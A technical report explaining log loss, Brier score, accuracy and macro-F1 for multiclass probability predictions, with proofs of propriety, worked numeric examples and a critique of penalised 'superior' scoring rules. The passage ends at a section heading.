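# Log loss, Brier score, accuracy and macro-F1 for multiclass probability predictions: what each rewards and where they disagree

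## Multiclass probability predictions and the four scores

Multiclass classification is the task of assigning each case to one of K classes, such as flower species, diagnoses or news topics, where K is usually three or more. Many classifiers give a probability to every class, and their builders usually summarize their quality on cases with known answers using log loss, Brier score, accuracy or macro-F1. Log loss and Brier score are computed from the probabilities themselves. Accuracy and macro-F1 are computed from labels derived from the probabilities, so they can rank the same two classifiers in the opposite order. The choice of score therefore partly determines which classifier ranks higher.

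### From a probability vector to a label

The output for one case is a probability vector, or forecast, of K numbers between 0 and 1, one per class, that sum to 1. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, give an example from the iris data, a classic set of flower measurements. The forecast for one flower is 70% setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica. If the flower is a virginica, virginica is the true class and the other two species are its competitors. Setosa is the top class, the one with the highest probability.

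A decision rule converts this vector into a label. The default rule predicts the class with the highest probability (the argmax). Silva Filho and colleagues note that one can adjust the rule when some errors are more serious than others or when the class mix changes. The Python library scikit-learn separates the two steps: predict_proba returns the vectors, and predict returns the labels. Its user guide, *Metrics and scoring*, describes the first step as predicting and the second as decision making. The second step loses a lot of information. For example, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) both become "first class" under the default rule.

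Once every case has a predicted label, a K-by-K confusion matrix counts the results. In scikit-learn, rows are true classes and columns are predicted classes; some other references swap the axes. The diagonal entry for class k is its number of true positives, TP(k). The rest of row k holds the false negatives, FN(k), which are cases of class k that received another label. The rest of column k holds the false positives, FP(k), which are cases of other classes that received label k. Each wrong label therefore counts twice, once as a false negative for the true class and once as a false positive for the predicted class.

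### The four formulas

There are N cases. In each case, p(k) is the probability that the forecast gives to class k, and y is the true class.

Log loss = the average over cases of −ln p(y)

Log loss runs from 0, when every true class gets probability 1, to infinity, and lower is better. It depends only on the probabilities given to the true classes. If even one true class gets probability 0, the average is infinite, so software usually clips probabilities at a small floor. Machine-learning papers also call log loss cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. exp(−log loss) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the classifier gave to the true classes.

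Brier score = the average over cases of Σ (p(k) − o(k))², summing over all K classes, where o(k) is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest

Brier (1950) proposed this form in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. A forecast scores 2 when it gives probability 1 to a class that does not occur. Many texts halve the score for two-class problems so that its maximum is 1. In this report, "Brier score" always means the sum form, which is also the multiclass default in scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss*. For one case, multiplying out the squares gives the equivalent expression 1 − 2p(y) + Σ p(k)², which is useful for proofs and for checking code.

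Accuracy = the number of cases whose predicted label is the true class, divided by N

Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It is the sum of the confusion matrix's diagonal entries divided by the sum of all its entries.

F1(k) = 2TP(k) / (2TP(k) + FP(k) + FN(k)), and macro-F1 = the plain mean of F1(k) over the K classes

Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each class, so a class with ten cases counts as much as a class with ten thousand. F1 for class k is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of k that are right) and recall (the share of true k cases that the classifier finds). Macro-F1 also runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Unlike the other three scores, it is not an average over cases, because it is not defined for a single case.

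scikit-learn warns that the literature contains two definitions of macro-F1 that are not equivalent. The version above, used by scikit-learn and by Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, is the mean of the per-class F1 values. The other averages precision and recall over the classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.

Sign conventions also differ. scikit-learn's model-selection tools negate log loss and the Brier score so that higher is always better, and much of the statistical literature does the same.

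### All four scores on four cases

Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and four cases whose true classes are A, A, B and C.

| Case | True class | Forecast (A, B, C) | Predicted label | −ln p(y) | Squared differences, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | A | 0.357 | 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 |
| 2 | A | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | B | 0.916 | 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.62 |
| 3 | B | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | B | 0.511 | 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.24 |
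| 4 | C | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | C | 0.916 | 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.54 |
| Mean | | | | 0.675 | 0.385 |

So log loss is 0.675 and the Brier score is 0.385. The geometric mean probability of the true class is exp(−0.675), or about 0.51.

Three of the four labels are right, so accuracy is 0.75. For macro-F1 one needs the confusion matrix:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
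| True B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Class A has one true positive and one false negative, so its F1 is 2/(2 + 0 + 1) = 0.667. Class B has one true positive and one false positive, which also gives 0.667. Class C has no errors, so its F1 is 1. Macro-F1 is the mean of the three, 0.778. The other version of macro-F1, computed from mean precision and mean recall, would give 0.833 because both means equal 0.833.

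Cases 2 and 4 have the same log loss because both forecasts gave the true class 0.4, but only case 4 produced the right label. Case 2 also has a somewhat worse Brier score, 0.62 against 0.54, because most of its remaining 0.6 went to one competing class, while case 4 split the 0.6 evenly.

### Proper and strictly proper scores

Log loss and the Brier score give forecasters no reason to report probabilities other than the ones they believe, which explains most of the scores' popularity. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score with this property because he saw forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system" by reporting whatever the verification formula rewarded, even when they expected different weather.

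The modern definition makes that wish precise. Let q be the true probabilities for a case, meaning the shares of each class among all cases with the same input features. Let S(p, k) be the loss for forecast p when class k occurs. The expected loss of forecast p is then

S(p; q) = Σ q(k) S(p, k)

A score is proper if S(q; q) ≤ S(p; q) for every forecast p and all true probabilities q, so that no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q, so that every other forecast does worse on average. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) use this lower-is-better form in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) reverse the inequality in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard reference, because they treat scores as rewards.

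It is easy to invent a score that fails the test, such as the probability that the forecaster gave to the class that occurred. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), reporting them scores 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 on average, while claiming certainty in the first class scores 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule the linear score and reject it for this reason, "despite its intuitive appeal".

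Log loss passes. The gap between the expected log loss of p and that of the true probabilities q is

Σ q(k) (−ln p(k)) − Σ q(k) (−ln q(k)) = Σ q(k) ln(q(k)/p(k))

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It cannot be negative because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. It follows that Σ q(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)) ≤ Σ q(k) (p(k)/q(k) − 1) = Σ p(k) − 1 ≤ 0, where the sums run over the classes with q(k) above zero. The first sum is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only if p(k) = q(k) for every class.

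For the Brier score the argument needs only school algebra. Using the expression 1 − 2p(k) + Σ p(j)² for the loss when class k occurs, the expected loss of p is 1 − 2Σ q(k)p(k) + Σ p(k)². The expected loss of q itself is 1 − Σ q(k)². Subtract the second from the first:

Σ p(k)² − 2Σ q(k)p(k) + Σ q(k)² = Σ (p(k) − q(k))²

The excess is the squared distance between the two vectors. It is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise.

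Some numbers may help. Keep q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and compare an honest forecaster with an overconfident one who reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

| | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.030 | 0.620 |
| Overconfident forecast (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.263 | 0.760 |
| Excess | 0.233 | 0.140 |

The honest forecaster's expected loss is far from zero, and no forecaster can get below it without better input features. Statisticians call this minimum the entropy of the score, and for log loss it is the Shannon entropy of q. A log loss of 1.03 might therefore be poor on one problem and the best achievable on another. Propriety guarantees only that honest forecasts score best on average. When the first class occurs, which happens half the time, the overconfident forecaster has the lower log loss, 0.223 against 0.693.

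Both excesses are zero when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Otherwise, the excess log loss depends on ratios of probabilities and the excess Brier score on differences, so they can rank forecasts differently. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). Forecast X is (0.9, 0.0999, 0.0001), which is nearly right except that it makes the rare third class a hundred times too unlikely. Forecast Y is (0.82, 0.16, 0.02), which is moderately off on every class. Y is better on log loss, with an excess of 0.025 against 0.037 for X, but X is much better on the Brier score, with an excess of 0.0002 against 0.0114 for Y. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and all real classifiers are imperfect. Strict propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected score.

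The logarithmic score is about as old as Brier's. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to I. J. Good's 1952 paper *Rational Decisions* (reprinted as Good, 1992). Neither Brier nor Good used the word "proper". Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of the concept to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, and Gneiting and Raftery think that Winkler and Murphy coined the term in 1968.

### What a useless classifier would score

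The lowest achievable log loss or Brier score varies from problem to problem, so a score means little without a reference point. Two forecasts that require no skill can serve as reference points.

The uniform forecast gives each of the K classes probability 1/K. Its log loss is ln K and its Brier score is 1 − 1/K, whatever the true classes are. For three classes these are 1.099 and 0.667, for ten 2.303 and 0.9, and for a thousand 6.908 and 0.999. Since all the probabilities tie, accuracy depends on the tie-breaking rule. If tied classes share the credit equally, as in the definition Gneiting and Raftery use, accuracy is 1/K.

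The class-frequency forecast is a tougher baseline. It gives every case the same vector, the share f(k) of each class in the data. Meteorologists call it climatology. The average loss of a constant forecast p on the data equals S(p; f), so the two proofs above, with f in place of q, show that f is the best constant forecast on either score. Its log loss is the entropy −Σ f(k) ln f(k), and its Brier score is 1 − Σ f(k)², the formula Brier gave in 1950.

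He illustrated it with ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 1 − (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.44. The difference of 0.02 is the squared distance between (0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8), as the proof shows. Forecasting no rain with certainty every time would have scored 0.6.

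For the four cases worked out earlier, the class frequencies are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the comparison looks like this.

| Forecast | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 0.675 | 0.385 | 0.75 | 0.778 |
| Class frequencies | 1.040 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.222 |
| Uniform | 1.099 | 0.667 | 0.333 with shared ties | depends on the tie rule |

The class-frequency forecast always predicts the most common class, so its accuracy is that class's share f, and its macro-F1 is 2f/(1 + f) divided by the number of classes K.

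The choice of baseline matters far more when classes are skewed. If the shares are 90%, 5% and 5%, the class-frequency forecast gets a log loss of 0.394, a Brier score of 0.185, an accuracy of 0.9 and a macro-F1 of 0.316. A classifier with a log loss of 0.5 on such data is worse than this forecast, which ignores the input, even though it is much better than the uniform forecast, which gets 1.099. As Brier also remarked, nobody knows the test set's class shares in advance. A fairer baseline takes the shares from the training data, and it will score the same as the test-share baseline or slightly worse.

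A skill score is the classifier's improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. For losses whose best value is 0, it equals 1 − (classifier's loss / baseline loss). With class frequencies as the baseline, the four-case classifier has a skill of 0.351 on log loss and 0.384 on the Brier score. These numbers are easier to read than the raw losses, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This doesn't affect rankings on a single test set, because every classifier's loss is divided by the same number. Averaging skill scores over several test sets is riskier, because each set has its own divisor and the order of two classifiers can change.

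## How log loss and the Brier score treat the true class, its competitors and near-ties

Real classifiers are imperfect, so their ranking on log loss or the Brier score depends on how much each kind of error adds to that score.

### Low probabilities on the true class

As the probability of the true class approaches 0, log loss grows without limit, while the Brier score for a single case never exceeds 2. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, so the table shows the score both when one competitor gets all of it and when two split it evenly.

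| Probability of the true class | Log loss | Brier score, one competitor | Brier score, two equal competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.620 | 1.215 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 1.960 | 1.470 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 1.996 | 1.497 |
| 0.0001 | 9.210 | 1.9996 | 1.4997 |

Every tenfold cut in the true class's probability adds ln 10, or 2.303, to log loss. Most of the Brier score's increase comes before that probability gets very small. When one competitor holds all the remaining probability, the Brier score rises by 1.12 as the true class's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but by only 0.04 as it falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

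A few cases where the true class gets a very low probability can therefore decide a comparison on log loss. A case that gives the true class a probability of 0.0001 adds as much log loss as 13 cases that give it 0.5, while on the Brier score it adds as much as four. In a test set of 1,000 cases, one case that gives the true class 10⁻¹⁵ adds 0.035 to the average log loss and at most 0.002 to the average Brier score. Clipping probabilities to a minimum value limits the effect, but the log loss then depends on the minimum chosen.

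When a two-class forecast gives an event probability p, its loss if the event doesn't happen minus its loss if the event happens is 2p² − 2(1 − p)² = 4p − 2 for the Brier score, a straight line. For log loss the difference is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is flattest at one half and very steep near 0 and 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) contains this comparison, with the log score divided by 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) so that the expected loss of an honest forecast covers the same range under both scores. After this rescaling, log loss changes less with p than the Brier score does between about 0.24 and 0.76, and more outside that range.

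Choosing between the scores therefore involves a judgment about small probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) argues that choosing the log score means treating 0.01 and 0.001 as quite different, while choosing the quadratic (Brier) score means treating them as very similar. If an event has a true probability of 0.01 and the forecast is 0.001, the expected log loss is 0.0141 above its minimum and the expected Brier score is 0.00016 above its minimum. If the true probability is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.491, an error of the same size, both excesses are 0.00016.

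If the rare class is a dangerous disease, log loss is the better choice because a tenfold underestimate matters a lot. The Brier score is safer when some of the test labels are wrong. If 1% of the labels are wrong and a classifier is so confident of the real class that it gives the recorded one a probability of only 0.0001, those cases add 0.092 to its average log loss but only 0.02 to its average Brier score. A more hesitant classifier would have a much lower log loss on the same wrong labels.

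### How the forecast divides the rest

Statisticians call log loss a local score because it depends only on the probability a forecast gives the true class, while the Brier score depends on the probabilities of all the classes. If class 1 is the true class, the forecasts (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a log loss of 0.693, but their Brier scores are 0.500 and 0.375.

To see where the difference comes from, write t for p(y) and m = (1 − t)/(K − 1) for the average probability of a competitor. Then, for one case,

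Brier score = K(1 − t)²/(K − 1) + Σ (p(k) − m)², summing over the competitors

The first part of the Brier score depends only on t, the probability given to the true class. The second measures how unevenly the remaining probability is spread over the competitors, and it is zero when they all get the same probability. For (0.5, 0.5, 0), where the true class has probability 0.5, the two parts are 0.375 and 0.125. For a given t, the Brier score ranges from K(1 − t)²/(K − 1), when the remaining probability is spread evenly, to 2(1 − t)², when it all goes to one competitor. With many classes, the second score is almost twice the first.

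Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, place the Brier score in a larger family, the kernel scores. If two classes are drawn independently from the forecast, half the Brier score is the chance that the first is wrong, minus half the chance that the two differ. The second term rewards spreading probability, so for a fixed probability on the true class, splitting the rest evenly gives a better score. Other kernel scores replace these two chances with average distances between classes, and the Brier score is the special case in which all classes are equally far apart.

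Wrong classes often aren't equally bad. Hilfiker and colleagues point out that confusing a Golden Retriever with a Labrador is a different sort of mistake from confusing it with an elephant. If the classes are Golden Retriever, Labrador and elephant, in that order, and the photo shows a Golden Retriever, the forecast (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has a better Brier score than (0.5, 0.5, 0), even though it gives the elephant a 25% chance. Log loss is the same for both. When classes have a natural order, such as mild, moderate and severe, the ranked probability score, which adds up the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities, reverses the Brier ranking. With "mild" as the true class, (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores 0.25 and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) scores 0.3125, where lower is better. Hilfiker and colleagues extend the idea to classes linked in any graph, including a tree of categories, and their score is also strictly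 proper. If some confusions are clearly less serious than others, a score of this kind is a better choice than either log loss or the Brier score.

### Why log loss is the only local choice

With three or more classes, log loss is essentially the only strictly proper score that is local, meaning that it depends on the forecast only through p(y), the probability given to the true class y. Any strictly proper local loss must have the form a(y) − b ln p(y), where b is a positive constant and a(y) may vary with the class but not with the forecast. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) attributes the theorem to Bernardo (1979).

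To prove this for smooth scores, let s₁(x) be the loss when class 1 occurs and the forecast gave it probability x, and define s₂ and the rest the same way. The expected loss is Σ q(k) sₖ(p(k)). If the score is proper, this sum is lowest at p = q, so moving a small amount of probability between classes at that point must leave the sum unchanged to first order. That requires q(k) sₖ′(q(k)) to be the same for every class. Let classes 1 and 2 have true probabilities u and v. A third class can take the remaining probability, so u and v can vary independently as long as u + v < 1. The condition u s₁′(u) = v s₂′(v) must hold for all such pairs, so both sides must equal a constant, −b. Then s₁′(u) = −b/u, and integrating gives s₁(u) = a − b ln u.

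The argument fails with two classes because v must equal 1 − u. The Brier score is then 2(1 − p(y))², which is also local, so the question of how to treat competitors arises only with three or more classes.

### For and against locality

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives the intuitive case for locality, which is that it "might seem unreasonable" for anything except the probability of the actual outcome to affect the score. The paper acknowledges that locality alone doesn't settle which scores are better.

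Log loss summed over cases also measures how likely the forecaster thought all the actual outcomes were, assuming the cases are independent (*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, 2018). If classifier A's average log loss is 0.01 lower than classifier B's on 1,000 cases, the total difference is 10, so A gave the full set of true labels a probability e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as high as B did. The Brier score has no comparable interpretation. This is the best reason to use log loss, and it is also why minimizing log loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood training.

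*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) makes a different argument for the log score, which is that it ranks forecasters better once the outcome is known. The Brier score can rank a forecast ahead of one that gave the true class more probability. If class 1 is true, (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) has a Brier score of 0.454, which is better than the 0.500 for (0.5, 0.5, 0). The effect is larger with a thousand classes, where a forecast with 0.3 on the true class and the rest split evenly scores better than one with 0.5 on the true class and 0.5 on a single competitor.

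Log loss scores each case only on the probability given to the true class, but errors in the competitors' probabilities still raise it over a whole test set, because the competitors in one case are the true classes in others. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a classifier reports (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Its log loss matches that of the true probabilities when class 1 occurs but is 0.693 higher when class 2 occurs. On average, its log loss is 0.347 above the minimum and its Brier score is 0.125 above.

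The case for the Brier score rests more on symmetry. Its expected value exceeds the minimum by the squared distance between forecast and truth, so it penalizes forecasting q when the truth is p exactly as much as the reverse. The economist Reinhard Selten made this kind of symmetry one of the axioms from which he derived the quadratic score in 1998. Log loss is asymmetric, so reporting 0.001 when the truth is 0.01 adds 0.0141 to its expected value, but reporting 0.01 when the truth is 0.001 adds only 0.0067. Whether that is a flaw depends on the problem, since underestimating a rare event is often the worse mistake. The competitors' probabilities also matter when a decision depends on which class comes second.

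### When a wrong label scores better than a right one

Suppose class 2 is the true class and the two forecasts are (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) and (0.51, 0.49, 0). The first gives the right label and the second gives the wrong one, yet the second has the better log loss and Brier score.

| Forecast | Label | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | right | 0.653 | 1.079 |
| (0.51, 0.49, 0) | wrong | 0.520 | 0.713 |

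The example comes from Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*. They call a score superior if every forecast with the right label scores better than every forecast with the wrong label, and they show that neither log loss nor the Brier score is superior when there are more than two classes.

It takes only a few lines to find how far the two groups overlap. Again let t be the probability of the true class.

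If the predicted label is correct, no competitor has a higher probability than the true class's probability t. The K probabilities sum to 1, so t ≥ 1/K and log loss is at most ln K. For the Brier score, each competitor's squared probability is at most t times that probability, so these squares sum to at most t(1 − t). The score is therefore at most (1 − t)² + t(1 − t) = 1 − t, which is at most 1 − 1/K. Both scores approach these limits as the forecast approaches uniform.

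If the predicted label is wrong, some competitor has a probability at least as high as the true class's probability t, so t ≤ 1/2. Log loss is then at least ln 2, and the Brier score is at least (1 − t)² + t², which is at least 1/2. Both scores can get arbitrarily close to these lower bounds when the forecast splits all its probability almost evenly between the true class and one competitor.

With ten classes, a right forecast can have a Brier score as high as 0.9 and a wrong one as low as 0.5. For log loss the limits are 2.303 and 0.693. With two classes the limits meet and the overlap disappears. By the bound 1 − t, a right forecast can score worse than a wrong one only if its top probability is below 0.5, so this is rare for confident classifiers and common on hard problems with many classes.

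The Brier score ranks a wrong forecast ahead of a right one less often than log loss does. Ahmadian and colleagues compared large numbers of randomly generated right and wrong forecasts. When the wrong forecast gave the true class more probability than the right one did, the Brier score still ranked the right forecast ahead about 63% of the time. Log loss never does, because it depends only on the true class's probability. Their random vectors may not resemble the output of real classifiers, so that figure is only a rough guide. They also argue that the Brier score always ranks the right forecast ahead when both give the true class the same probability. This holds for three classes but can fail with four. If class 1 is true, the right forecast (0.30, 0.29, 0.29, 0.12) scores 0.673, while the wrong forecast (0.30, 0.31, 0.20, 0.19) gets a better, lower score of 0.662.

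### Adding a penalty for wrong labels

Ahmadian and colleagues repair the ordering by adding a constant to the loss of every case with a wrong label:

Penalised Brier score = Brier score + (K − 1)/K if the label is wrong

Penalised log loss = log loss + ln K if the label is wrong

Each constant is the worst score that a right forecast can get, so adding it to the wrong forecasts makes every one of them score worse than every right one. In the example, the wrong forecast's Brier score rises from 0.520 to 1.187, and its log loss from 0.713 to 1.812.

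The penalised scores remain strictly proper because adding a proper score to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper score. The penalty is proper because it is a multiple of the error rate, and no forecast has a lower expected error rate than the true probabilities, whose top class is the most likely one. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) gives this argument to replace the earlier paper's proof, which relied on the false assumption that an honest forecaster is never penalised.

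The proof requires a rule that picks exactly one label when probabilities tie, but the released code counts a tie as correct if the true class is among the tied classes. A uniform forecast is therefore never penalised. With true probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), its expected penalised Brier score is 0.667, compared with 0.953 for the honest forecast. Exact ties are rare in real-valued outputs but occur in low-precision arithmetic.

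Ahmadian also shows that the original penalties are larger than necessary. A penalty is large enough if it exceeds the gap between the worst score a correct prediction can get and the best score a wrong one can get. That gap is (1 − 1/K) − 1/2 = (K − 2)/(2K) for the Brier score and ln K − ln 2 = ln(K/2) for log loss.

| Classes | Brier gap | Original Brier penalty | Log loss gap | Original log loss penalty |
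|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 1.609 | 2.303 |
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.950 | 2.303 | 2.996 |

Whether the penalties help in practice is less clear. The 2024 paper tested them on nine sets of sensor and environmental data with 3 to 13 classes. For each set, the researchers trained a neural network, used each score to choose when to stop training or which saved version to keep, and measured macro-F1 on test data. The penalised score led to a higher macro-F1 in all 18 comparisons for each base score, with gains of 0.03 to 7.1 points out of 100 for the Brier score and 0.15 to 8.6 for log loss. However, Ahmadian later reported that the released code added the penalty to a Brier score averaged over classes. This is equivalent to a penalty of K − 1 on the summed Brier score, or 12 for thirteen classes, which is large enough to make the score close to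 a simple error count.

In the 2026 paper, Ahmadian ran a more careful test on two ten-class datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Ahmadian trained networks under four conditions per dataset, some with less data or noisy labels, and then chose checkpoints using different penalties. The table averages results over the four of these eight conditions that were hard enough to be informative. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

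| Penalty added to the Brier score | Macro-F1 | Expected calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.633 | 0.194 | 1.230 |
| Just above 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.208 | 1.235 |
| 0.9 (original) | 0.648 | 0.225 | 1.246 |
| 50 | 0.653 | 0.248 | 1.271 |

As the penalty increases, macro-F1 rises and calibration gets worse. In the planned comparison, the original penalty of 0.9 did better than the one just above 0.4 by 0.0036 (95% interval −0.0020 to 0.0092). On another dataset, with 47 classes, the larger penalty brought no gain.

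The experiment also can't show whether the ordering of right and wrong forecasts matters, because the control Ahmadian planned turned out to be a rescaled version of the penalised score. The control blended the Brier score with the error rate and was supposed to lack the ordering property. Averaged over a test set, however, the penalised Brier score equals the Brier score plus the penalty times (1 − accuracy), so it adds no information to the Brier score and accuracy. Choosing checkpoints directly by macro-F1 did about as well as any penalty, averaging 0.7006 over the five informative conditions, against 0.6845 for the plain Brier score.

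### Is the ordering a defect?

Ahmadian considers a metric defective if it can rank a wrong answer ahead of a right one. That is reasonable if people will only ever use the label. But a score for probabilities is meant to measure how good those probabilities are, and one case gives little evidence of that.

Suppose both forecasts in the example come from calibrated classifiers. A forecast of (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) then produces the right label 34% of the time and has an expected Brier score of 0.667. A forecast of (0.51, 0.49, 0) produces the right label 51% of the time and has an expected Brier score of 0.500. The second forecast is more useful because it rules out a class. In the example, the first happened to be right and the second wrong.

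If instead both classifiers face the same cases and the true probabilities are (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), the average scores are enough to identify the bad forecast without any penalty. The second classifier's expected Brier score is 0.164 above the minimum, and its expected log loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a class that occurs 33% of the time.

The penalty also creates a jump at every tie. If class 1 is true and the forecast is (0.49, 0.51, 0), shifting two percentage points from class 2 to class 1 lowers the Brier score from 0.520 to 0.480, but lowers the penalised score from 1.187 to 0.480.

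The penalised Brier score's ordering of single forecasts does not carry over to averages either. Suppose classifier A is right on 60% of cases, with forecasts like (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and wrong on the rest, with near-ties like (0.51, 0.49, 0) where the second class is the true one. Classifier B is right on 62% of cases, but with forecasts like (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), and its wrong forecasts are the same as A's. A's average penalised Brier score is 0.475 and B's is 0.856, so A gets the better score despite its lower accuracy. Someone who cares about labels should therefore report accuracy or macro-F1 next to a proper score, which is simpler and easier to interpret than a penalised score.

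### Why two proper scores can disagree about imperfect forecasts

In the earlier example with a rare third class, log loss and the Brier score disagreed even in expected loss, which doesn't depend on which class happens to occur. A more extreme pair of forecasts makes the cause easier to see. The true probabilities are again (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), forecast X is (0.90, 0.09999, 0.00001), and forecast Y is (0.80, 0.17, 0.03).

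| | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.060 | 0.0002 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.038 | 0.0168 | 0.90 |

Y is better on log loss, but X is far better on the Brier score. They have the same accuracy and macro-F1 because both always predict class 1. The losses for each outcome show why log loss and the Brier score disagree.

| Class that occurs | Share of cases | Log loss, X | Log loss, Y | Brier score, X | Brier score, Y |
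|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.223 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 9% | 2.303 | 1.772 | 1.620 | 1.330 |
| 3 | 1% | 11.513 | 3.507 | 1.820 | 1.610 |

X has the lower loss on both scores when class 1 occurs, and the higher loss otherwise. The third class occurs in only 1% of cases, but it adds 0.080 to X's average log loss relative to Y's, and just 0.002 to its average Brier score. X would rank first on log loss if it gave the third class a probability above about 0.00009.

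The log loss ranking therefore depends on events that a small test set may not contain. The third class never occurs in 37% of test sets with 100 such cases, and X then almost always has the lower log loss.

For small errors, excess log loss is approximately ½ Σ (p(k) − q(k))²/q(k). An error of a given size therefore adds more to log loss on a rarer class, but adds the same amount to the Brier score on any class. Both excesses are zero at the true probabilities, so the two scores can disagree only when ranking imperfect forecasts. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) illustrates this with two loss curves that have the same lowest point but rank two imprecise predictions in opposite order.

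If forecast P lies between the truth and forecast R on every class, P is better than R on both scores. Hu and Kash call scores with this property accuracy-rewarding. The Brier score has it because every squared difference shrinks. For log loss, moving from R to P raises probabilities that are too low and lowers probabilities that are too high by the same total amount. Each unit gained lowers the expected loss by at least 1, and each unit lost raises it by at most 1, so the expected loss falls. The rule does not cover X and Y because, although X is closer to the truth than Y on all three classes, X is too low on the third and Y is too high.

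Disagreements like this also affect training. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that different proper scores lead to different parameter estimates. This matters whenever no setting of a model's parameters reproduces the true probabilities, because fitting the model with log loss then gives a different approximation to them than fitting it with the Brier score.

How often the choice of score changes a ranking in real data is an open question. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* mentions a comparison of two sets of UK inflation forecasts in which the quadratic, ranked and logarithmic scores gave similar rankings, while Bickel's comparisons of the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic scores gave different ones. *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* notes that researchers who find little effect have usually tried only a few popular scores. In Merkle and Steyvers's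 own test of a much wider family on forecasts of world events, conclusions varied greatly between scores.

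## How accuracy and macro-F1 turn probabilities into labels

Accuracy and macro-F1 depend on both the forecast and the rule that turns it into a label, while log loss and the Brier score need no such rule. The usual rule, predicting the most probable class, is the best possible one for accuracy but often a poor one for macro-F1.

### Accuracy and the top class

Suppose the true class probabilities for a case are q(1) to q(K). Label k is correct with probability q(k), so the most likely class is the best label for accuracy. Accuracy scores each case separately and averages the results, so giving every case its most likely class also maximizes expected accuracy over a whole test set.

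Nothing else in the forecast counts. The table compares four forecasts for cases whose true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Forecast | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the truth | 0.5 | 1.030 | 0.620 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.5 | 1.094 | 0.663 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.5 | 2.313 | 0.971 |
| (0.39, 0.41, 0.20) | 0.3 | 1.060 | 0.644 |

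The first three forecasts have the same top class, so they get the same accuracy on any test set, even though one is exactly right, one is nearly uniform and one is far too confident. The fourth has the best log loss and Brier score of the three wrong forecasts, but its accuracy is 20 points lower because it puts the first two classes in the wrong order.

### Is accuracy an improper score?

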